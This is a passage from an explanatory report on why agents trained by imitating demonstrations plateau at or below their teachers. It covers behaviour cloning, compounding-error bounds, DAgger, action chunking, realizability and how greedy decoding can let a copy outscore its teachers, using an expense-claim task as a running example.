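# Imitation plateaus: why agents trained on human demonstrations copy human mistakes and detours

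## How an agent learns from demonstrations, and what it means to plateau

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task by giving it recordings of someone doing it. Engineers use it for robot arms, self-driving cars, game-playing programs and, more recently, AI agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. Much of its appeal is that people can often show what they want more easily than they can write a rule for scoring it. But an agent that only copies tends to stop improving at or below the level of the people it copies, and it picks up their mistakes and detours along with their skill. The level at which it stops is the imitation plateau.

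Imitation learners plateau partly because of their goal. In their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) point out that these agents are meant to reproduce the expert's behaviour and are generally not designed to outdo the expert. They also list exceptions, which add a further mechanism to improve on what the agent copied.

The approach goes back to the late 1980s. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau (1988) trained a small neural network on simulated road images to steer a test vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. In a follow-up, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, he trained the network to copy a human driver, using about five minutes of driving. He noted that a driver who stays in the middle of the road never demonstrates how to return to it.

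### The vocabulary, through an expense claim

Filing an expense claim is a good example because it is familiar but takes many steps. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 computer tasks from XLANG Lab and collaborators, includes an expense claim task. The agent has to follow a written guideline, find the right amounts in messy receipts, check them against e-mail and a bank account, recover employee details from an earlier report, react to a new e-mail that arrives partway through, and submit the claim.

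At each step the agent observes something, such as a screenshot and the instruction, and takes an action, such as clicking or typing. The whole sequence of observations and actions in one attempt is a trajectory, and the number of steps is the horizon. Horizons on this benchmark are long, with leading agents averaging more than 300 steps per task. If a clerk is recorded filing the claim so that an agent can copy it, the recorded trajectory is a demonstration. Santana (2025) explains in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that the demonstrator can also be a hand-written program or an already trained agent, and that experimenters often prefer these because they can produce millions of steps on request.

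A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and it is usually a neural network. On the inbox screen, it might assign a probability of 0.8 to opening the airline's message and 0.1 to typing in the search box, and split the remaining 0.1 among all other actions.

To score a policy, we attach a number called a reward to each step of a trajectory. The sum of these rewards is the return. For the expense claim, the simplest choice is a reward of 1 at the end if the claim is right and 0 otherwise. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π, which is its average return over many attempts. With the 0-or-1 reward, J is the success rate.

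The scoring method determines whether a detour counts as a fault. *OSWorld 2.0* checks the final state against a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task, and accepts any route to that state. A clerk who opens forty e-mails one by one to find the right one gets the same credit as a clerk who searches for it. The detour lowers the score only if the attempt reaches the step limit (150, 300 or 500 steps) or if the scoring method deducts a little for every step.

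### What behaviour cloning optimises

Behaviour cloning is the plainest form of imitation learning: supervised learning, with the situation as input and the demonstrator's next action as the correct answer. The training procedure adjusts the network to

minimise Σ −log π(a | s), summed over all recorded steps,

where s is the situation at a step, a is the action the demonstrator took there, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to that action. Santana derives this in three moves. Start with the probability that the policy would have picked every recorded action, which is a product of one probability per step if one treats the steps as independent. Take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum without moving its maximum. Then flip the sign, so that making the recorded actions likely becomes a matter of minimising a loss. A step where the policy gave 0.8 to the clerk's click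 adds about 0.22 to the sum (using natural logarithms), and a step where it gave only 0.1 adds about 2.3.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same objective to a pretrained language or vision-language model. Most computer-use agents that learn from recordings do so through SFT.

It helps to know where the loss bottoms out. A proof in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) splits the expected loss into two parts:

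expected loss = (unpredictability of the demonstrator) + (average divergence of the policy from the demonstrator)

The unpredictability is an entropy, which training cannot change. The divergence is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It reaches zero only when the policy gives every action the same probability as the demonstrator does, which requires that the network can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly, a condition called realizability. Suppose that at some screen 70% of clerks check the bank first and 30% go straight to the form. The ideal clone will also go straight to the form 30% of the time, even if doing so usually gets the claim rejected.

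The objective contains no reward, so no term measures whether the claim went through or how long it took. It also unintentionally gives longer searches more weight. If one clerk finds the hotel receipt in three clicks and another takes thirty, the slower search contributes ten times as many terms to the sum. Developers can select for success when they choose the training data. *CUA-Master* (2026), a recipe for training computer-use agents, fine-tunes on trajectories that have passed verification. A check like that keeps failed claims out of the training set, but a correct claim with thirty wasted clicks still passes unless the check also counts steps.

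The sum also covers only situations the demonstrators encountered. When the agent acts on its own, it may reach others, a difference called distribution shift. In those new situations, one error can lead to more (compounding error). This is why the survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a low imitation error does not guarantee success when the agent is running.

### Two gaps

Write "best" for the best possible policy, "demonstrator" for the policy behind the recordings and "copy" for the trained agent. Then

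J(best) − J(copy) = [J(best) − J(demonstrator)] + [J(demonstrator) − J(copy)]

The copy's total shortfall, J(best) − J(copy), is the sum of two gaps with different causes and mostly different remedies. The demonstrator gap, J(best) − J(demonstrator), is how far the demonstrator falls short of the best performance. The copying gap, J(demonstrator) − J(copy), is how far the copy falls short of the demonstrator.

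Here are two expense-claim agents with invented success rates, both stuck at 60%.

| | Best possible | Demonstrators | Copy | Demonstrator gap | Copying gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95% | 62% | 60% | 33 points | 2 points |
| Agent B | 95% | 93% | 60% | 2 points | 33 points |

Agent A copies careless clerks almost perfectly, so recording another ten thousand claims by the same clerks could raise its score by about 2 points. Agent B copies excellent clerks badly. Hiring even better clerks would barely help it, but a larger network, demonstrations of more unusual situations or corrections during practice might help a lot. Someone who knows only that an agent scores 60% can't tell which kind it is without the demonstrators' own score on the same tasks, under the same rules.

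Sagheb and Losey, in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, draw nearly the same distinction for robots. They separate the ideal policy a person is trying to convey, the imperfect policy the person actually follows while demonstrating, and the policy the robot learns. The person might miss the puck at air hockey, press the wrong joystick button, or take a convoluted path to the target. Their ideal policy is what the teacher meant to convey, but the best possible policy can be something no teacher had in mind. On the expense claim described above, for example, the agent in *CUAWright* (2026) wrote two small tools instead of opening each e-mail and running each bank search by hand: an 18-line script that opens an e-mail by its subject line and prints the contents, and a 12-line script that types queries into the bank's search. Hardly any clerk would record a demonstration like that, so clerks could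 not close the whole demonstrator gap just by being more careful.

Theorists have other names for the copying gap. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) uses "imitation gap" for its average over the random draw of demonstrations, and Foster and colleagues call it regret to the expert. Theorists also make different assumptions about the demonstrator, which often causes confusion. The 2022 paper describes the usual demonstrator as nearly optimal, and Santana says behaviour cloning assumes that the expert acts optimally. On that assumption the demonstrator gap is zero or close to it, so any plateau must come from a failure to copy. Foster and colleagues state that their demonstrator can be any policy, so their guarantees cover only the copying gap. Even when that gap shrinks to zero, the agent can still be as far below the best policy as its demonstrator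 was.

Both gaps are differences in score, so an agent can have a copying gap of zero without copying its demonstrators' behaviour exactly. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) proves that a learner can sometimes match a demonstrator's reward where matching its behaviour is impossible. For example, an agent that always checks the bank before the inbox, when its teachers did the reverse, has a copying gap of zero if the claims come out equally well. The copying gap is negative when the agent outscores its teachers. If the clerks succeed 62% of the time and the agent 70%, the gap is minus 8 points. The demonstrator gap can't be negative, by the definition of "best".

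### Three observations that share a name

People use "plateau" for at least three findings.

An agent can stop improving at the demonstrator's level. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term "ceiling" for this limit, which the quality of the demonstrations imposes even on perfect imitation. Agent A has nearly reached this point, where the copying gap is about zero and only the demonstrator gap remains.

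An agent can also stop improving before it reaches the demonstrator's level, as Agent B does. This leaves a copying gap, whatever the size of the demonstrator gap.

In the third sense of the word, a plateau means that the score stops rising as developers add demonstrations. This can occur with either of the other two findings. An agent that has caught up with its teacher has nothing more to gain from extra recordings of that teacher, and an agent that keeps drifting into unfamiliar situations may not gain from them either. *CUA-Master* brings in reinforcement learning "to break through the capability plateau", but it is unclear from that phrase alone which sense is meant.

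Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) give a clear example of a flat curve in *KlaskTron-IL*. They studied Klask, a tabletop game in which two players steer magnetic pegs from beneath the board and try to put a ball in the opponent's goal. The demonstrator in this experiment was a trained agent, not a person. The researchers cloned it in simulation from 80,000, 250,000, 1 million and 5 million recorded steps, with five training runs at each size. With more data, the clones got steadily better at predicting the demonstrator's actions in situations held back from training, with the share of variation they accounted for (R²) rising from 0.44 to 0.67. But at all four sizes, their goal difference was roughly 0.015 goals per episode below the demonstrator's. The confidence intervals overlap, so play could have improved slightly, but no improvement was clearly visible even with sixty times the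 data.

Sohm and colleagues read this as a sign of compounding error, which fits the numbers, but they have not separated out the effect of having an opponent. In this report's terms, the curve is flat and the copying gap stays open. There was also room to improve on the teacher, which won only 10% of its games against a recreational human player, so even an agent that copied it perfectly would have lost to hobbyists.

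### Reinforcement learning, the contrast

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy on its own attempts, using the reward that cloning leaves out. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes standard imitation learning as the same decision problem with the reward function removed. In RL the agent tries the task, receives a score, and shifts probability towards the actions that went with high scores. REINFORCE, one of the oldest algorithms of this kind, uses the same log π(a | s) terms as behaviour cloning, but the steps come from the agent's own trajectories and each term has a weight that depends on the return. This method doesn't limit the agent to a demonstrator's level, but the agent has to find a better action by exploring before the reward can reinforce it. A beginner clicking at random might never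 file a correct expense claim, so developers often train an agent by cloning first and then by RL.

*HOIST* (2026) compares extra demonstrations with reward-based practice for a humanoid robot positioning a suspended load. After 50 demonstrations, the simulated robot's placement was off by 22.4 cm (the sum of its errors along the two horizontal directions). Thirty more demonstrations reduced the error to 18.6 cm, while thirty practice attempts with a reward reduced it to 6.3 cm. On the physical robot the difference was smaller, with an error of 8.6 cm after more demonstrations and 6.4 cm after practice, and either method roughly doubled the error in the load's angle. We can't tell from these results which of the two gaps practice reduced, because it improves the score directly and can reduce both.

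In on-policy correction, which lies between cloning and RL, a person or a stronger model supplies the right action in situations the agent itself has reached. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, used all three kinds of training on a two-armed robot with human-like hands. They began with 200 demonstrations per task, then had an operator take over when the robot got into trouble and added those corrections to the data, and finally trained the robot with RL. They skipped a later stage if the earlier one had left no systematic failures. The final robot succeeded 20 times out of 20 on each of five short tasks. The operator's corrections address distribution shift, and so the copying gap. But they are still human demonstrations, so training on them rewards agreement with the operator even where a quicker way of doing the task exists.

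## Theory: how small copying errors grow over a task

Suppose an agent has learned to file expense claims from recordings of a clerk, and it picks the clerk's action 999 times out of 1,000 on screens from those recordings. Nobody has measured its accuracy on the unfamiliar screens that a wrong click can lead to, so its error rate over a whole task may be higher than 1 in 1,000.

### The quadratic bound

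Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total penalty from such errors can grow with the square of the number of steps in a task. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (bad). Let e be the probability that the copy picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the situations in the demonstrator's own trajectories. A developer can estimate e by testing the copy on recordings held out from training. For simplicity, assume the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation.

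Now start the copy and the demonstrator from the same place. Until the copy's first slip they go through the same situations, so the measured error rate applies, and the chance that the first slip comes at any particular step is at most e (if the error rate is the same at every step). After the slip, the recordings put no limit on what the copy does, so the worst case is a cost of 1 for every step that remains. A first slip at step 1 can cost T, a first slip at step 2 can cost T − 1, and so on. Adding these up gives

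copying gap ≤ e × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = e × T(T + 1)/2

which is about half of eT². If the errors come mostly at the start of the task, each one can spoil nearly all of it and the total can approach eT². People usually quote the bound in that form: copying gap ≤ eT².

Suppose T = 100, e = 0.001, and the agent never recovers from its first slip. By step t it has slipped with probability 1 − 0.999^t, and summing this over the 100 steps gives an average of 4.9 bad steps per attempt. If something corrects the agent immediately after every slip, the average is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The 4.9 figure is slightly misleading because about 90% of attempts contain no slip, while the rest average 51 bad steps each.

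Longer tasks are much worse, as the table shows for the same e of 0.001.

| Horizon T | Attempts with a slip | Bad steps if the agent never recovers | Bad steps if each slip is corrected at once | eT² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 300 | 26% | 41 | 0.3 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 368 | 1 | 1,000 |

No proof can give a smaller bound from e and T alone, because in some problems the loss does grow quadratically (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*). In one of these problems, a program predicts a sequence item by item and takes its own last output as input. For e = 0.001 and T = 100, the paper's formula for this problem gives 4.7 expected mistakes.

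The squared term arises partly because errors are counted at every step. If success depends only on whether the claim goes through, a slip can lose at most one claim, and the copying gap is at most the chance of making any slip, which is no more than eT. The gap in success rate is then at most 9.5 percentage points on a 100-step claim and 26 on a 300-step claim.

### DAgger and recoverability

An agent that has only seen flawless work has no examples of how to get out of trouble, which is what Pomerleau noticed about drivers who stay in the middle of the road. Ross and colleagues proposed a way to collect those examples, which they called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation):

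1. Record the demonstrator doing the task, and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the current policy do the task, and save every situation it reaches, including those its own mistakes led to.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the data so far, and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a number of rounds, then keep whichever policy does best in a validation test.

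In step 2, the demonstrator can take some of the actions. Early policies make so many mistakes that they spend their time in states a better policy would never visit, and the demonstrator's actions help them leave those states.

The bound for DAgger depends on the recoverability constant μ, which is the most that one wrong action by the agent can add to the total cost if the demonstrator then takes over for the rest of the task. If the agent opens the wrong e-mail, a clerk who takes over can close it and carry on, so μ is 1 or 2. If the agent submits a claim that nobody can withdraw, μ can be as large as the number of steps left.

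To get from μ to a bound, imagine a series of attempts in which the copy acts for the first k steps and the demonstrator finishes, with k running from 0 to T. Two neighbouring attempts differ in who takes one action. That changes the cost only if the copy and the demonstrator disagree at that step, and then by at most μ. Going from all demonstrator to all copy takes T such changes, so

copying gap ≤ μTe

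where e is now the error rate in the situations that the copy itself reaches. This is a harder quantity to keep small than the e of the quadratic bound, and keeping it small is the purpose of steps 2 to 4. With T = 100 and e = 0.001, the bound is 0.1 bad steps for μ = 1 and 0.5 for μ = 5. For μ = 100 it is 10, the same as eT², so DAgger's guarantee is no better than plain cloning's on a task where one slip ruins everything.

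Ross and colleagues prove that after roughly μT rounds, at least one of the policies meets this bound, give or take a constant. Here e is the error of the best single policy on the situations from all rounds. The proof assumes unlimited attempts per round and a strongly convex loss (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). Their simple linear learners had such a loss, but deep networks generally don't. The proof also doesn't establish how small e can get. If no policy the learner can represent agrees with the demonstrator, e stays large no matter how many rounds are run.

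In experiments with the racing game Super Tux Kart, the track floated in space, so the kart could fall off. A policy cloned from a human player kept falling off at about the same rate however many laps it copied, because the laps were nearly all alike and it learned little from them about recovering. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each adding one lap's worth of data, the policy never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so the recordings didn't show Mario pressed against a wall. The cloned policy would end up in that position and stay there.

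In a third experiment, on reading handwritten words letter by letter, DAgger made much less difference. It got 85.5% of letters correct, compared with 83.6% for ordinary training. The learner's previous guess was only a small part of its next input, so a wrong guess did little damage.

Compounding error may not fully explain these results. The kart learner applied a linear formula to a shrunken image, and the Mario learner worked from image features while its demonstrator, a planner, had access to the game's internal state. Both learners were probably unable to represent their demonstrators exactly, and DAgger may have helped partly for that reason.

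### When the quadratic penalty disappears

The eT² bound treats e as a fixed number. In practice e depends on the data, and a longer task provides more recorded steps to learn from. In 2024 Foster and colleagues redid the analysis in terms of the number of demonstrations, n. They found that for one important class of problems the quadratic growth with T disappears, even without any queries to the demonstrator.

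A simplified version of the argument needs only a little probability. Suppose the learner is choosing among M candidate policies, none of which acts at random, and one of them is the demonstrator's. Consider a candidate that would depart from the demonstrator somewhere in a fraction q of all trajectories. The chance that n independent demonstrations all fail to expose it is (1 − q)^n, which is at most exp(−nq). One contradiction is enough to eliminate it, since it gave a recorded action probability 0 and the log loss −log 0 is infinite. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that survives training has

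q ≤ ln(M/δ)/n

With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, q is at most 1.8%. The formula for q doesn't include the horizon. If R is the largest total reward an attempt can earn, the copying gap is at most R × q. When every step counts, R equals T, so this bound grows in proportion to the horizon instead of its square. The bound doesn't depend on the horizon when only the final result counts, because R is then 1.

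This is consistent with the older bound. For a given e, slips do the most damage when each one spoils a separate attempt. In that case, the fraction of attempts containing a slip is about eT. Training has already pushed that fraction below q, so eT² is at most qT.

Foster and colleagues prove a result of the same form for candidates that give probabilities to actions, as neural networks do. It depends on several assumptions:

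- The demonstrator's policy is realizable, so one of the candidates matches it exactly.
- The demonstrator is deterministic. For one who varies, the guaranteed gap shrinks more slowly, generally with 1/√n instead of 1/n.
- One set of parameters serves all steps. A learner with a separate policy for each step has far more candidates, ln M grows with T, and the extra factor of T comes back.
- The learner minimises log loss, and training actually finds the minimum.
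- The class of candidates isn't too rich for the amount of data. Real networks have infinitely many settings, so a measure of their complexity takes the place of ln M.
- The demonstrations are independent of one another, and the agent later faces the same mix of tasks in the same environment.

Under the same assumptions, Foster and colleagues prove that querying the demonstrator gives no gain in the worst case. For example, if one expense claim in a thousand is in a rare currency, an agent that gets 1,000 attempts with a clerk to consult may never meet one, just as 1,000 recordings may not contain one. Either way, the agent has to guess when one comes up later. On particular tasks, a few well-chosen questions can still save a lot of recording. In their experiments, which included an Atari game, the copying gap did not grow with the horizon.

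### Robots and other continuous actions

A policy that presses one of ten buttons can match its demonstrator exactly, but one that must set a joint to 31.42 degrees will be off by some fraction of a degree at practically every step. If any difference counts as a slip, e is 1 and both of the bounds above are useless. For a robot, it matters how large the differences are and whether they grow.

Small copying errors can grow exponentially over a task, as Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. For example, an error of 0.1 mm that grows by 5% per step reaches 13 mm after 100 steps and 1.7 metres after 200.

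Errors can grow exponentially even in stable systems. Simchowitz and colleagues consider systems in which the effect of a push dies away exponentially, with or without the demonstrator steering. The demonstrator is deterministic and smooth (similar positions lead to similar actions). For any method that learns from recordings alone and outputs a smooth deterministic policy, there are such tasks on which the policy's errors when it acts are exponentially larger in T than the best achievable error on the demonstrator's own situations. Adding the same random noise everywhere doesn't help. Neither does switching from cloning to RL on the recorded data, because the result depends on the form of the policy, not on how it was trained.

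The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own physics and its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator keeps its own world stable but would destabilise the other, and the recordings don't contain enough information for the learner to tell which world it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds but would copy the demonstrations very badly. So a learner that copies well will destabilise one of the two worlds, where small errors will compound. The argument depends on the learner not knowing the physics.

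In a simulation of one of these hard systems, an ordinary clone drifted steadily away from the demonstrator. Sending no commands at all produced a larger error at first, but that error stopped growing and ended up smaller than that of every learned policy tested.

The theorem does not cover policies that jump abruptly between actions, commit to several actions at a time, or vary their randomness with the situation. Action chunking and diffusion policies, both popular in robotics, are of this type. A diffusion policy generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. In the simulation, a diffusion policy did better than the ordinary clone, and chunking improved it further. Plain cloning also works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. But if the system is unstable, so that a small push grows unless corrected, no method that learns only from ordinary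 expert recordings can avoid exponential error in the worst case.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows when two of these remedies are enough. Action chunking means predicting a run of actions from a single observation and carrying them out without observing again. This can limit error, although control engineers usually advise against acting without feedback, because errors in a cloned controller grow through feedback. If the arm is slightly off, the policy responds badly to the unfamiliar position and moves the arm further off. Chunking interrupts this loop for a few steps, during which a stable system settles by itself. If the system is stable without feedback and the chunks are long enough, the error over the whole trajectory is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations,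 with no dependence on T. The chunks can be fairly short, because the required length grows only with the logarithm of the system's stability constants.

Many robot arms meet the stability condition because a fast low-level controller moves the hand to whatever position the policy outputs. In a simulated tool-hanging task with such a controller, success rose sharply when the robot executed slightly longer chunks. Predicting long chunks but using only the first action did not have the same benefit. On a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

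For unstable systems, they recommend adding random noise to the commands that reach the machine while the demonstrator acts, but recording the action the demonstrator intended. The noise keeps pushing the machine slightly off course, so the recordings show how to come back. Training on an equal mix of these and undisturbed demonstrations gives an error that grows at most in proportion to T, provided that the system and the policies are smooth and the demonstrator can recover from small disturbances. In the running-robot test, recording the noisy commands instead of the intended actions was catastrophic. The undisturbed demonstrations are needed because a policy that learns only from disturbed runs can be slightly wrong about the undisturbed path.

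Noise injection did about as well as DAgger on that robot without running the learned policy during data collection, which weakens the case for repeatedly asking the demonstrator what to do. However, the demonstrators in these tests were trained policies, and people may find noisy controls harder to handle. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues themselves doubt that plain noise suits highly dexterous robots.

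### Demonstrators the learner cannot represent

Language models choose from a finite list of tokens, so the exponential results don't apply to them directly and Foster and colleagues' result should. Yet developers often find that on-policy distillation beats SFT. On-policy distillation is a kind of on-policy correction in which the student model writes its own answers and a stronger model supplies the probabilities it would have assigned to them. Its advantage may come from something other than reducing compounding error.

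Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* that the reason is realizability. They tested small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters) on Countdown puzzles, school word problems from the GSM8K collection, and harder competition mathematics. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 8, 3, 2 and 1 make 24 as 8 × 3 × (2 − 1).

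For each task, they improved a base model with RL and used it as the demonstrator for a fresh copy of the same base model. Because the two share an architecture, the student can represent the demonstrator by reaching the same weights. One student learned by SFT on the demonstrator's answers and another by on-policy distillation. For comparison, they trained other students by SFT on demonstrations they classed as non-realizable. These were the reference solutions to the puzzles for Countdown and, for GSM8K, answers from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model that solves over 95% of the problems.

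With the realizable demonstrator, SFT matched the demonstrator's accuracy on all three tasks, and distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. With the non-realizable demonstrator, a larger model, SFT fell well short and did more harm to the student's other abilities. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, that student lost over 2 points, while students of the realizable demonstrator lost at most half a point.

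This is good evidence that copying a long answer token by token can work, but weaker evidence that realizability made the difference. The realizable demonstrators were only a few hundred RL updates away from the student's starting point, so their closeness to the student could also explain the result. Testing a distant demonstrator with the same architecture would have separated the effects of closeness and realizability. The comparison also doesn't show directly that on-policy distillation would have closed the gap, because no student was trained that way from the non-realizable demonstrators.

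The mathematical part of the argument is better supported. Zhang, Gai and colleagues prove that SFT, or any other method that learns only from recorded answers, can struggle even when a task has only one step, so errors cannot compound. In their construction, each question has three possible answers. The demonstrator nearly always gives a correct answer that the student cannot produce. The student can produce the other two answers, but only one is correct, and the demonstrator gives it only once in C times. The demonstrator scores 100%, and the student could too. But if C is 100, 99 in 100 demonstrations contain nothing the student can use. The number of demonstrations the student needs grows in proportion to C.

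For example, a clerk filing expense claims might add up the receipts in her head and type the total. An agent that can't do the sum in one step needs to see someone use a calculator, but she hardly ever does. An agent that can ask her about its own attempts is better off, because it can try the calculator and find out whether she approves.

Asking the demonstrator doesn't always work either, because its approval has to track what earns reward among the things the student can do. Zhang, Gai and colleagues illustrate this with points on a plane, where a point scores if its height is above zero and the demonstrator aims 2 to the left of the origin and 2 up. A student that can move only up and down settles at height 2 and scores 97.7% of the time. A student that can move only along the rising diagonal must move right to go up, so it settles at the origin and scores 50% of the time. In a test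 with real models, distillation from one 7-billion-parameter demonstrator raised a student's average on AIME, a competition mathematics exam, from 25.0% to 32.8%, while another demonstrator of the same size raised it only to 27.1%.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, reach a related conclusion for tasks with many steps. An agent doesn't have to reproduce a demonstrator's habits if it can represent the demonstrator's value function, meaning the total reward to expect after each possible action when the demonstrator takes over from there. The value function can be far simpler than the demonstrator's policy. For example, a clerk may choose between two equally good menus by some private rule, but the value function gives both the same number. They prove that representing the value function is enough for an agent that can query the demonstrator, but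 not generally for one that learns from recordings alone. In their experiments on standard control tasks, their method OVI did better than both cloning and DAgger, so querying alone, as in DAgger, did not provide the whole benefit. OVI's lead was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the demonstrator's.

### Which explanation fits which agent

For robots, compounding error is still the first cause to suspect, and the remedy depends on how stable the system is. An arm with a good position controller can use action chunking. A car doesn't return to its lane by itself if the driver stops steering, so the chunking guarantee doesn't cover it, and it needs demonstrations of recovery. Driving agents can also learn to rely on the wrong cues, which is a separate fault. The Klask clones also steered continuously, and their flat curve could come from poor realizability as well as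 from compounding error.

Agents that choose among distinct moves or tokens are closer to the setting of Foster and colleagues. If the demonstrator is a similar model, SFT on enough of its trajectories should leave only a small copying gap. Most computer-use actions also fit this setting, since a click anywhere on a button has the same effect. Dragging a slider or drawing a shape is more like robotics.

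When the demonstrator is a person, realizability is doubtful. A clerk remembers the trip, knows which colleague always forgets the hotel receipt, and may be looking at a piece of paper next to the screen. The agent sees only the screenshot, so it can't always tell why the same screen calls for different actions. This breaks the assumption behind the reassuring result, so the older worry about long tasks applies again, especially for actions that can't be undone, such as submitting a form. The before-and-after studies address how much these agents gain from corrections in practice. The 2026 experiments can't settle this, because their mathematics problems have no environment that changes in response to the model's actions.

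## Theory: why a perfect copy inherits its teachers' faults, and when it can beat them

A perfect copy makes its teachers' mistakes about as often as they do, because the loss is lowest when the policy takes each action as often as the teachers do. Yet under some conditions a copy can outscore every person it learned from.

### A short route and a long one

Imagine 100 people who all need to open the same form. Sixty go through the menus, which takes 12 steps, and forty use the search box, which takes 7. The routes part at the first click and meet again only when the form opens. If the copy gives probability p to the menus, its average loss at that first click is

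−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.6/p = 0.4/(1 − p), so the loss is lowest at p = 0.6, where it is 0.67. A copy that chose the menus with probability 0.9 would have a loss of 0.98. A copy that always used the search box would be the fastest, but its loss would be infinite because it gives probability 0 to the menus, which sixty people used.

The agent's step count then depends on how it turns probabilities into actions. The right-hand column shows what happens if the majority is reversed.

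| Average steps | 60 use menus, 40 search | 30 use menus, 70 search |
|---|---|---|
| The people | 10 | 8.5 |
| Copy that samples | 10 | 8.5 |
| Copy that decodes greedily | 12 | 7 |
| Learner that sees the cost of each step | 7 | 7 |

Greedy decoding picks the more popular route, whatever its length, so the copy is 2 steps slower than the people when the longer route is more popular and 1.5 steps faster when the shorter one is. Only a learner that is given the route lengths finds the short route in both cases.

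Even in the right-hand column, the greedy copy only ties with the seventy people who already use the search box. If instead all 100 people switch between routes, each searching on 70% of days, everyone averages 8.5 steps and the greedy copy beats them all. The training data look the same in both cases if nobody has labelled the recordings by person.

Greedy decoding also picks the most common action at each step, which may not produce the most common route. Suppose 40 people search, while the other 60 open the menus and then split evenly among three paths. Searching is the most common route, with 40 people against 20 for each menu path, but the greedy copy opens the menus because 60 people did. Mistakes that start with the same click are counted together at that step, even if they differ later.

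### When errors cancel

Greedy decoding removes errors that are scattered across many wrong actions, and reinforces errors that most people share. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this. It defines a model as transcending its teachers if it scores higher than the best of them. It assumes that all the teachers face the same mix of situations, that each recorded action comes from a teacher picked at random, and that the learner has unlimited data and can represent any policy.

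Under these assumptions, a copy that samples its actions from its learned policy can't outperform its best teacher. Its policy is the average of the teachers' policies, so its expected reward is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best teacher's.

Lowering the temperature changes this. Sampling at temperature τ means raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling them to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the 60/40 split between menus and search becomes 69/31, and at 0.1 it becomes 98/2. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable action. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature makes the copy transcend if and only if the greedy copy does. The outcome therefore depends on whether the teachers' most popular action is better than what the best teacher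 does.

A greedy copy, which always takes the action its teachers are most likely to take, provably beats them in two cases. One is a single teacher who knows the right action but sometimes acts at random. Even if the teacher picks at random from ten possible actions 90% of the time, they take the right one 19% of the time and each wrong one only 9% of the time, so the greedy copy always takes the right one.

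The other case is a group of specialists. Suppose five clerks each know the accounting code for a different one of five equally common types of expense, and guess at random among ten codes for the rest. Each clerk is right 28% of the time. For any expense, the clerks as a group choose the right code 28% of the time and each wrong code 8% of the time, so the greedy copy is again always right.

That result depends on the guesses being random. Suppose instead that a clerk who doesn't know the code always enters "miscellaneous", which is always wrong. Each clerk is now right 20% of the time. But for every type of expense, four clerks out of five choose "miscellaneous", so the greedy copy does too. It is never right, which makes it worse than every teacher.

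Adding more teachers is little help if they tend to make the same errors. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical work on majority voting, gives the number of independent voters that n correlated voters are worth, as measured by how much their vote share varies:

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

where γ is the correlation between voters. With γ = 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. And if a situation misleads most of the group, adding voters of the same kind can't rescue the vote.

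*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several of the 15 language models it tested got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The study did not train a copy on the models' answers, so it is evidence about voting and only indirectly about imitation. The vote may also have scored lower simply because it gave weaker models an equal say.

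Like voting, a student's own learning can filter out some of a teacher's errors. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove that for linear learners with a squared-error loss, a weak teacher's value depends on the errors that remain after this filtering. Two equally inaccurate teachers can therefore help the same student by very different amounts.

### The chess experiment

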